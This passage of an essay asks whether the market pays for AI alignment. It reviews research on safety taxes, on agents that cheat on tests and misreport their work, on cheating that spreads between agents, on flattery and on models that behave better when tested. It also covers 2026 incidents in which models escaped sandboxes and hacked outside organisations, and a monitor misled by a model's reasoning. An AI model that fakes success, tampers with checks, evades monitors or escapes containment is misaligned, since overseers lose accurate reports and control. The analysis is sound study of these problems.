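In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to rewrite other models' answers and tested it on 11 models without retraining it for each. With a 7-billion-parameter version, harmlessness rose by 23.8% on average, and helpfulness rose by 21.9% on the two sets of safety-related questions. The 68.9% improvement in helpfulness given in the abstract is the average for empathy and reasoning in ordinary dialogues. Truthfulness improved by only 4% on average, and for GPT-4 it fell slightly. Overall, the answers became safer and more useful, which counts as better behavioural alignment. Nobody tested whether the models' aims had changed, but they presumably had not, since the method leaves the original model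 untouched.

Another of the ten papers is evidence for a positive tax. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with RLHF. Its scores from the reward model rose steadily, while its translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Of the many remedies they tried, averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF worked best, but like the others it gave up some alignment to recover lost abilities. Averaging only the lowest layers of the network improved both alignment and abilities, which gives AE Studio some support. But the main finding is that a tax exists and that developers can reduce it.

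Two more of the papers seem to be about performance alone. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes training models to criticise flawed solutions instead of imitating correct ones, which raised scores on six mathematics benchmarks by 4–10%. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model generates many candidate plans, combines the better ones and refines the results. The method solved more than 98% of the problems in two planning benchmarks. Higher scores on these benchmarks aren't evidence that a model is trying to do what its user wants. If improvements like these count as alignment, almost any improvement does, and the claim that alignment pays becomes true by definition.

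A commenter on the essay worried that companies would use the same confusion to claim alignment subsidies for ordinary capabilities research. That seems likely, given how easily capabilities papers ended up in a list meant to show the benefits of alignment.

### Windfalls, and safety that still costs money

Some people use the term *alignment windfall* for an investment that is expected to help align very powerful AI and also raise a company's profits within the next 3–12 months. If it is expected to lower profits over that period, they call it an *alignment tax*. That period is much shorter than the five years in the earlier example of a company's plans, so some investments that count as taxes would eventually pay for themselves.

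RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the standard example of alignment work that also makes a product more valuable. Before GPT-4's release, a version trained only to be helpful suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow down AI progress, and OpenAI would have struggled to sell that version. Another example is Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant that breaks a question into small steps people can check, because its users' reputations depend on the answers. Tools that help developers see what goes on inside a model may also be commercially valuable, at least for the companies that sell them.

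The properties that usually cost money are rather different:

- **Robustness to hostile inputs.** Training an image-recognition model to resist deliberate tricks can make it worse at ordinary images.
- **Robustness to new situations.** A company that cares only about situations like those in its training data has no need to look for sleeper agents, models that behave well until something triggers them.
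- **Safe exploration.** Preventing a system from trying harmful things while it learns takes extra controls.
- **Avoiding power-seeking.** A system that gathers resources or colludes with other AIs may earn more in the short term.

Most items on this second list concern rare or unfamiliar situations, where motivational alignment matters most. That fits the weak version of the long-term-only argument quite well. Companies will fund alignment that improves everyday work and tend to neglect the rest, though a robot maker might pay for safe exploration because an accident would be highly visible.

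Companies can also miss profitable alignment methods. A startup usually makes small changes to what already works, and if it discovers such a method, it has a reason to keep it secret. Publishing these methods, or testing unproven ones, could therefore change what companies do without changing their motives.

### Safety training in reasoning models

More recent research on alignment taxes has concentrated on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax through a simple difference:

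**change in reasoning = reasoning performance after safety training − reasoning performance before it**

If the change is negative, its size is the tax. For example, if a model's score on a mathematics test fell from 80% to 74%, the tax would be six percentage points.

Several groups have found such a tax. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Huang and colleagues showed in 2025 that safety training can disrupt a model's reasoning, and others found that the trade-off improves when the safety examples contain shorter reasoning.

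Training a model to reason can also weaken the safety training it already had. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes this problem and how restoring the model's safety then makes its reasoning somewhat worse. Safety can weaken even when the reasoning examples are harmless. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studied the problem with 10,000 examples that contained no harmful content. A keyword search flagged 146 of them, nearly all because they mentioned the poison ricin in a scientific context.

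Safety training may therefore cost a company money and also weaken its model's reasoning. Some methods reduce the loss in reasoning. *ThinkSafe* has a model generate its own safety examples instead of copying them from a larger model, which gave a better balance of safety and reasoning in two model families. Other researchers freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

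These results don't transfer directly to the largest commercial models. The main experiments on reasoning-induced misalignment used models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and in 2022 Anthropic found a tax in models of that size but not in its larger ones. The safety in these experiments also consists largely of refusing dangerous requests, which prevents misuse by the customer. By contrast, training a coding agent to stop tampering with tests could easily have a negative tax, because the customer gets working software.

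### What buyers choose

Public evidence about what buyers will pay for is mostly indirect. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of a similar size, and thinks they would have preferred it even if OpenAI had used much more computing power to run the untuned models. Customers' choices are better evidence than contractors' ratings. But untuned models are very awkward to use, so the preference mainly shows that people will pay for a model that does what they ask. It doesn't show how much more they would pay for one that does so 99% of the time instead of 98%.

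Image generators are a less encouraging case. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with safety restrictions that also blocked some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and became more popular. Leike notes that the products differed in other ways too, so the restrictions may not have been the reason. If they were, customers were avoiding safety measures that restricted them to protect other people, as one would expect with an externality.

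Businesses that delegate work to agents have more reason to care about alignment, because they pay for the mistakes. Suppose a business pays $1 per task for an AI agent and spends another $5 of staff time checking and correcting its work. A better-aligned agent costs $1.10 but cuts the staff time to $4.50. The total falls from $6 to $5.60, so the business should pay the extra 10% that Leike feared might be prohibitive. But if the better agent only avoids mistakes that the staff never find, they will spend just as long checking and correcting its work, and the total will rise to $6.10. The business then has good reason to go back to the cheaper agent.

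## Failures that customers notice and failures they miss

A business that goes back to the cheaper agent won't see any sign in its accounts that this was a mistake, because nobody records the errors the better agent would have avoided. The argument that alignment matters only for the long-term future depends on many faults going unnoticed like this.

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that a company would have to solve alignment to win the race to powerful AI. One reader replied that safety does matter for sales, but that customers reward a system for *appearing* to do what they want. Companies would therefore try hard to avoid another embarrassment like Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, but put much less effort into finding out whether a model was deceiving them. The methods that prevent embarrassment, such as more RLHF, might also stop working on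 more powerful systems. The reader added that research with a direct commercial payoff is the least likely to lack funding, so people worried about a catastrophe should draw attention to research that has no such payoff.

Someone else defended Aschenbrenner by pointing out that he was also counting on governments, the press and industry standards, which might test models more thoroughly than customers do. That is a reasonable defence of his conclusion, but it implies that customers alone are not enough.

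Customers can end up rewarding the wrong agent when its work is hard to check. Suppose a business gives two agents the same 100 tasks. The first completes 30 and reports that it failed the other 70. The second completes 25, fakes another 15, and reports 40 successes, so it looks better on the reports alone. Before choosing, the business checks four of those 40 reported successes at random. If its staff can recognise any fake they look at, they have an 86% chance of finding at least one. If the work is so hard to judge that they recognise only one fake in ten, the chance is about 14%, and the business will probably buy the worse agent.

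Cybersecurity benchmarks have a similar problem. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three sets of instructions, and checked all 1,518 attempts individually. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. In the other passes they cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. All but one of the models did this. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some instructions made four of the models cheat more. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from one popular benchmark. A buyer who relied on that figure could have badly overestimated what these models can do.

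### Work that looks finished

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, described similar problems in his own work. He wrote that AIs exaggerate what they have done, play down problems, and stop early while reporting that they have finished. On very difficult tasks they often cheat without making this clear. He would consider a human colleague who behaved like this pathologically dishonest, though he warns against taking the comparison too far.

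Greenblatt once asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reorganise a program so that it could switch between operations and respond to interruptions. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, and presented this as compatibility with older code. The existing tests all passed, because the code they tested hadn't changed. On another occasion, an AI ran a script to set up some new computers, got error messages, and reported only that the job was done. Another AI merged several solutions to a problem without properly flagging that one of them had a much better score because it cheated, and Greenblatt wasted time improving the result.

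When Greenblatt asked a model directly whether it had followed all its instructions, it typically answered right away that it hadn't. A customer could get the same answer but would have to know to ask. Other models may be less likely to disclose their failures. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit to cheating when asked.

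Greenblatt found it useful but unreliable to have a second AI review the work. Misleading write-ups often fooled the reviewers, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Their ratings could be surprisingly unrelated to real progress, partly because the attempts that cheated accomplished less but looked better. In the worst cases, he could design instructions and checks that solved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and about 50% of another. Designing them took human judgement, which many customers hope to need less of when they buy an agent.

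Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded these models for looking successful on work that was hard to grade, and left them with a loose collection of bad habits he calls *apparent-success-seeking*. He doesn't think the models have coherent secret goals. These habits make the work worse, so this kind of misalignment costs customers money, contrary to the strong version of the long-term-only argument. But customers may take a long time to find out. Even Greenblatt, a specialist who was looking for such problems, often thought he was making good progress before realising that he wasn't.

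His evidence is mostly his own experience with two models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, along with impressions from other people. His use of AI is also unusual, because his agents run for long periods without supervision, often on tasks that are very hard or difficult to check. He expects people who do ordinary programming and watch the AI closely to have much less trouble. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less but is less competent on vaguely specified tasks. His account is therefore weak evidence about the average customer in early 2026, but more informative about the autonomous work that AI companies hope to sell next.

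### Four ways to fix it

Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that within a year this behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main limits on AI's usefulness. He thought there was about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. To allow for more capable models taking on harder work, both forecasts are for tasks about as difficult for 2027 models as his own tasks were for 2026 models. But he thought similar problems would very likely persist on work that is very hard to check, where human experts often disagree and judging an answer may be almost as difficult as producing one.

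AI companies have their own reason to fix much of this, because they want AIs to do their research. Greenblatt describes four ways they might fix it, some of which would help safety research much more than others.

A company could collect better data and grading mainly for the capabilities tasks it can check fairly easily. Safety research that is hard to check might then barely improve. The company could instead organise its research around easily measured scores and train AIs to be extremely good at raising them. This might greatly speed up capabilities research, even if many intermediate steps were hard to judge, but it would not help with the harder safety work.

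Scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people supervise AI on work they would struggle to judge unaided, would be more useful. Greenblatt mainly has in mind tasks where people largely agree on what counts as good work. He expects these methods to help with parts of safety research, but not nearly enough for people to hand all of it to AIs.

The remaining approach is to rely on good behaviour carrying over from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't. Greenblatt thinks this would mostly or fully solve the problem if the AIs aren't scheming. He expects it to achieve very little by default if they are, presumably because a scheming AI would behave well on the checkable tasks anyway.

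He concludes that commercial incentives "don't solve the problem but might help a bunch". He worries most that people will soon need AIs to work alone on very confusing questions, such as how to align AIs far more capable than humans. Companies can make a lot of money without AIs that do this well. They may not notice if their AIs do it badly, since the results could look impressive to everyone able to review them.

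The market can still reward some work that customers can't check. People already pay lawyers, consultants and doctors for work they can't judge themselves, and a company whose AI gave reliable advice in these fields could presumably charge a lot for it. But clients trust such professionals partly because bad advice tends to come to light eventually, in a lost case or a failed treatment. Bad advice on aligning future AIs may not come to light until it is too late to change supplier.

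Greenblatt also explains how commercial pressure could make misalignment worse. Companies keep the training methods that produce good behaviour in real use. If training rewards cheating but customers complain about models that cheat, the models that do best overall will be those that cheat in training and behave well for customers. A scheming AI would behave this way, because it would do whatever training rewards and otherwise look as good as possible until it had more power. Other kinds of AI would too, and there may be ways to train models that avoid the problem. Nobody has shown that this is happening in commercial models. If it did happen, a fall in customer complaints could mean that visible misalignment had become hidden.

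### What newer models do

Newer models seem to have improved on the faults that are easiest to notice. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the test results that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 4.6% of the model's summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported a finding that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Eight months after Greenblatt's forecast, this is roughly what he expected for the easier cases.

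The improvement has not been steady. Andon Labs has models run a simulated vending machine business. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in several Claude models, an improvement in Opus 4.8, and then a step back towards the earlier models in Fable 5. The owner of a real business might not complain about an agent that made money by deceiving suppliers, at least until the suppliers found out.

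Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is harder to interpret. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) ran it on tests designed to tempt models into cheating. It cheated about 10% of the time on average and hardly at all in most of the tests, while Opus 5.5, the next best model, cheated about 30% of the time. At first, peralice suspected that the automatic graders were wrong about the few cases of cheating, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded fine. A closer look showed that some of the descriptions were false, because the model had reported numbers that differed slightly, but significantly, from those in its code.

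In one test where Fable 5.2 did cheat often, peralice added a line at the start of the instructions stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work, and the large drop comes from a single unusual test. But if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a business that tries out an agent before buying it may get better behaviour during the trial than afterwards. The business could try putting the same line at the top of every job.

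Anthropic's researchers looked for this problem using tools that read a model's internal activity. They searched for signs that the model had recognised a test and that this had affected something it chose to do. They found strong signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but with looser safeguards), 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little idea of whether recognising a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, it is hard to know how far to trust the reassuring parts of the audit.

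Some evidence about hard-to-check work also comes from Anthropic's account of testing Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific planning, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no report from these tests had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how original a small variation on existing work was. The low scores may mainly reflect a very difficult task, and poor judgement isn't necessarily misalignment. Still, most of these users would probably have been happy to pay for the model.

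### A fault that users liked

Customers sometimes notice the behaviour and like it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which it praised terrible ideas and encouraged reckless decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI later explained that it had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the existing signal that limited flattery. People who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions.

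This complicates the idea that companies will fix whatever customers can observe. Users could read every word of the flattery, but they were less likely to notice that they now had too high an opinion of their business plans, and they might not blame ChatGPT when the business failed. The market did correct the problem quickly, because the flattery was so extreme that it became a public joke. A model that was only slightly too flattering might have kept its good ratings and never embarrassed anyone.

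### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly use agents in teams, and an agent that behaves well alone may behave badly in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. The agents ran on six commercial models, though most used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid registered the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

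Each agent got a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write special code just to pass them. An agent that couldn't finish the task was supposed to stop and explain why. An honest agent had to either report the faulty test or submit a program that would fail it.

When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% of agents cheated. Most of the increase seems to have come from one sentence in the team's instructions, which explained that code passing the tests would count as accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone,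 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that didn't get it.

When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat didn't always prevent this. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file also cheated.

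When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the file didn't label the cheat, and 82% cheated if the file labelled it as accepted.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that a reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a warning | 20% |
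| An accepted cheat and a warning | 82% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them don't mean much.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. This time, none of the code was labelled as accepted. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating carried over to new problems more within a single conversation, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty file.

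For a customer, this means one uncaught mistake can lead to many more. In a real company, the "accepted" label might come from an automated check or from a manager too busy to read the code. The customer may also have tested only one agent before buying 50, and the cheating rate in that test is a poor guide to how the 50 will behave together.

Google DeepMind saw something similar in a group of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent discovered that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by changing what its symbols meant. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent proofs and copied the method. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

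This kind of cheating should be among the easier problems for the market to fix, because the customer ends up with broken software. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests, which takes little effort and requires no change to a model's aims. Customers could also switch to a better model. When shown a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But choosing a model this way is harder than that result suggests, because the same model cheated about 30% of the time in peralice's tests. Vaid also cites another study from 2026 in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

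Vaid acknowledges that the experiments have limits. Most started with a planted cheat, and all used programming problems with a single faulty test. They don't measure how often agents in real companies come across a first cheat to copy.

### Whether warnings will come first

A more hopeful view is that hidden misalignment will become apparent. If misaligned AIs cause smaller problems before they can cause a catastrophe, companies will have commercial reasons to deal with the misalignment in time.

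This came up in an argument over a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of stopping the development of superhuman AI. They argue that researchers can only test alignment methods on AIs too weak to take over the world, and that the methods then have to work the first time on AIs that could. They compare this to testing whether a colleague would make a good dictator by giving him pretend power over a town. He knows the townspeople can still throw him out, so you learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army.

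An alignment researcher replied that there will be no single jump from the town to the country, because companies release a new model every few months, and each one does longer and more important work than the last. The colleague would run the town, then a province, and only later the country. He would have to hide his intentions perfectly the whole time while still making mistakes at everything else, which the researcher found very unlikely. If AIs develop a tendency to act secretly for their own ends, the researcher argued, it should grow or shrink gradually from one model to the next, and people should see it in the real world well before it could kill everyone.

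If this is right, the argument that alignment matters only in the long term is probably wrong, because customers would start tracing failures to misaligned models within a few years, and research to prevent those failures would become worth paying for. Recent models offer some evidence for this, since they misbehave in many ways, often clumsily, and outsiders keep catching them.

But this reply assumes that AIs will stay bad at hiding their aims for long enough to give people useful warnings. Suppose that, on a capability scale from 0 to 100, AIs could hide their aims reliably from 50 but couldn't take over until 80. Researchers would catch some schemers below 50 and learn from them. Between 50 and 80 they would catch almost none, which would look like the improvement they had hoped for. Another participant in the discussion described a situation like this, though not as a prediction. The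 participant agreed that researchers would probably get some chance to study scheming AIs, but worried that AI might progress too quickly for them to use that chance well.

The length of the dangerous gap also depends on how well AIs cooperate with their successors. An AI that expects later models to have different aims has a reason to act early, even if it will probably fail, and an early attempt would warn people. If it doesn't mind whether it or a later model takes over, it can wait. The researcher who expected early warnings doubted that AIs would be so patient, but agreed that scheming and collusion are among the harder things to study.

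Some of the evidence on whether AIs could hide misbehaviour is worrying. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judges that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It bases this partly on experience with earlier models and on its own tests, but acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

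Warnings also have to reach somebody who will pay to act on them. When Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic judged the same misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. If so, most customers would never have seen these warnings in their own work. The models also made no attempt to conceal what they had done, so incidents like these are useful warnings about recklessness but provide much less evidence about an AI that is trying not to get caught.

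Even a clear warning may not lead to the right fix. Critics of the hopeful view complained that companies already see many failures, apply one-off patches, and treat the falling failure rates as progress. The researcher who expected early warnings accepted that people might explain them away, and that we could have many chances to fix the problem and miss them all.

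## When regulators, courts and the public make misalignment costly

A company is more likely to act on a warning if it could lose the right to sell its product by ignoring it. Regulators can block a release, and courts can make a company compensate people who never bought anything from it. So a company may have a commercial reason to prevent failures that its customers would never notice.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

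In 2023, Aschenbrenner argued that a company would need to solve alignment to win the race to powerful AI, mainly because of this kind of pressure. He wrote partly to convince readers who only wanted to beat China or build amazing products that they should still want much more alignment research.

He began with how suddenly people can react to a danger. In February 2020 he was worried about covid and despaired that society wasn't paying attention. A few weeks later, America was in lockdown. He thought people were making the same mistake about AI when they imagined a world much like today's, except that one company has an extremely powerful model. He expected pressure from the press, employees, boards and governments to become far more intense as AI improved, especially after frightening incidents such as people using AI to hack big banks or the government.

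He then asked whether anyone would let a company deploy a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity. No drug regulator would approve a medicine with that risk. He didn't think people would accept "probably not" as an answer if they asked whether a superhuman AI would go haywire.

Alignment methods have depended on people supervising the model, and people can't reliably supervise a system that writes 100,000 lines of code too complicated for them to understand. A company might therefore finish a superhuman system and still be unable to show that it was safe. Alignment would then be the "binding constraint" on deployment, and more computing power or cleverer algorithms wouldn't bring the release any closer. Even if nobody feared extinction, a company could hardly deploy a model across the economy if it couldn't reliably stop the model from breaking the law.

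Aschenbrenner expected society's response to be a "dumpster-fire" and acknowledged that it might achieve nothing. But a clumsy response could also be too cautious, which would make a convincing solution to alignment even more valuable.

The argument seriously challenges the idea that alignment matters only for the long-term future. Customers just need the work to be right, but a regulator may ask how a system would behave in situations that nobody has tested. That is a question about motivational alignment, and a company that can answer it has a commercial advantage. If a new model would earn an extra $300 million a month, and doubts about its safety delay it by two months, then research that would have settled those doubts was worth up to $600 million. However, the company gets permission by convincing people, and a convincing report may be cheaper to produce than an aligned system. How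 much this pressure improves alignment therefore depends on how hard regulators and the public are to fool.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of its task in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

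TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September and that the kill switch failed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting around a fee to access data. Anthropic judged that these had "minimal real-world impact", but some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, so the company had to brief the White House and notify each agency.

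OpenAI and Anthropic stopped a lot of work. OpenAI explained its first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and a later one in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic described its pauses in training and outside testing in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and Southern (2026) reported Anthropic's decision to cut off live internet access in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

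| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
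| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Live internet access for internal evaluations | Suspended in October |

OpenAI wrote that securing its research had "incurred great cost and delays". It also estimated that its new monitoring of models uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. This adds less than 20% to OpenAI's total costs, because much of its computing goes to other things. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes a spokesperson's assurance that the company won't pass the cost directly to customers, so its investors will presumably bear it.

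The clearest support for Aschenbrenner came on 28 September, when OpenAI announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Customers would probably have liked the persistence, but OpenAI didn't release the more capable model because it wasn't satisfied with how it behaved.

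Still, OpenAI set that standard itself, and no law required the delay. Political pressure may have played a part, since the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI could also lower the standard, because its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

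Not all of the companies' recent safety spending was a response to public pressure. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in a push that began in April, months before the disclosures, and its product teams paused most new features. It also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month that spring, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or reward hacking. Anthropic acted because its models had become attractive to well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using far more autonomous agents than its security systems had been built for.

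One commentator thinks even Anthropic gives safety less priority than would be best for its business over the next 3–12 months. If so, companies were investing less in safety than their own business interests warranted, and the incidents may partly have corrected that mistake.

### Safer models or stronger cages

Much of the new spending went on containment. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Anthropic moved its riskier tests into stronger sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and built an automatic filter that blocks a model's attempts to escape and alerts a person. These measures, like locking the test files in the earlier coding agent example, do not change the model's aims.

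This affects the forecast because a company that can show its safeguards work may not need to show that its models are aligned. In Anthropic's simulated version of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. But the filters that Anthropic ships with Claude Fable 5, its general-release model, would have blocked all three of the original incidents, and that seems to have been enough for most commercial purposes.

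Public scrutiny created some demand for research into what models are really doing. In July, Anthropic had explained that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation. Its researchers then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made little difference to what the model did, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also examined the model's internal activity, which weakly suggested that some of its statements were inconsistent with its internal state. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

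Anthropic had a public failure to explain, and its first explanation had turned out to be too generous. That gave it a commercial reason to do this sort of research, which the long-term-only argument implies companies don't have. But this is only one case, and the company was already unusually interested in such questions and might have done the research without any pressure.

Anthropic also agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate for at least eight weeks, and to let employees share confidential information with it. While assembling records for METR in August, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

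However, outside scrutiny is limited by the tests available. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks didn't reveal misalignment this severe, so a regulator relying on them would probably have approved Mythos 5 too. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which looks for signs of sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. If a model can get past a monitor this way without any apparent plan to deceive, a licence based on such monitoring provides little assurance of safety.

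### Customers who stayed

The incidents don't seem to have put many customers off. OpenAI decided on 7 August that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and launched GPT-6 Astra about a month later. Demand was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Some customers may still have left. For example, a business might have cancelled a large contract while thousands of individuals signed up.

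Customers had sensible reasons to stay. The worst incidents happened in tests where the companies had deliberately removed safeguards, so subscribers using the ordinary product weren't exposed to the same behaviour. They also had no obviously safer supplier to switch to, since Meta had disclosed a similar incident, and leading companies lose little business to each other when they all have the same problem.

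An incident can even make a model look impressive. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta jokingly paraphrased Anthropic's announcement as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." Few businesses want an agent that breaks into other companies, but some may want to know that an agent is capable of doing so.

### How liability works, and where it runs out

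Liability is the most direct way to turn an externality into a private cost. If a company must fully compensate everyone its AI harms, it will prevent a $1 million loss whenever doing so costs less than $1 million, even if the victim has never heard of the company.

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812, including interest and fees, after the airline's chatbot misled him about how to claim a bereavement fare. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline had to pay, rather than the chatbot's developer. An AI developer loses money in such cases only if its business customers demand compensation or switch to another supplier.

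Claims against developers are also making some progress. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue most of her lawsuit against the companion chatbot maker Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product for her claims about defects in its design. This could matter a great deal, because people injured by a defective product don't always have to prove that its maker was careless. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the design was defective.

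In both cases the victims knew that a chatbot was involved, but victims of an autonomous agent may not know that an AI was. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident, even though it had the complete record of what its model did. It eventually searched about 481 million transcripts for other incidents. A small business that found a few strange entries in its server logs would have little chance of tracing them to an AI test on another company's computers, and it can't sue if it can't identify a defendant.

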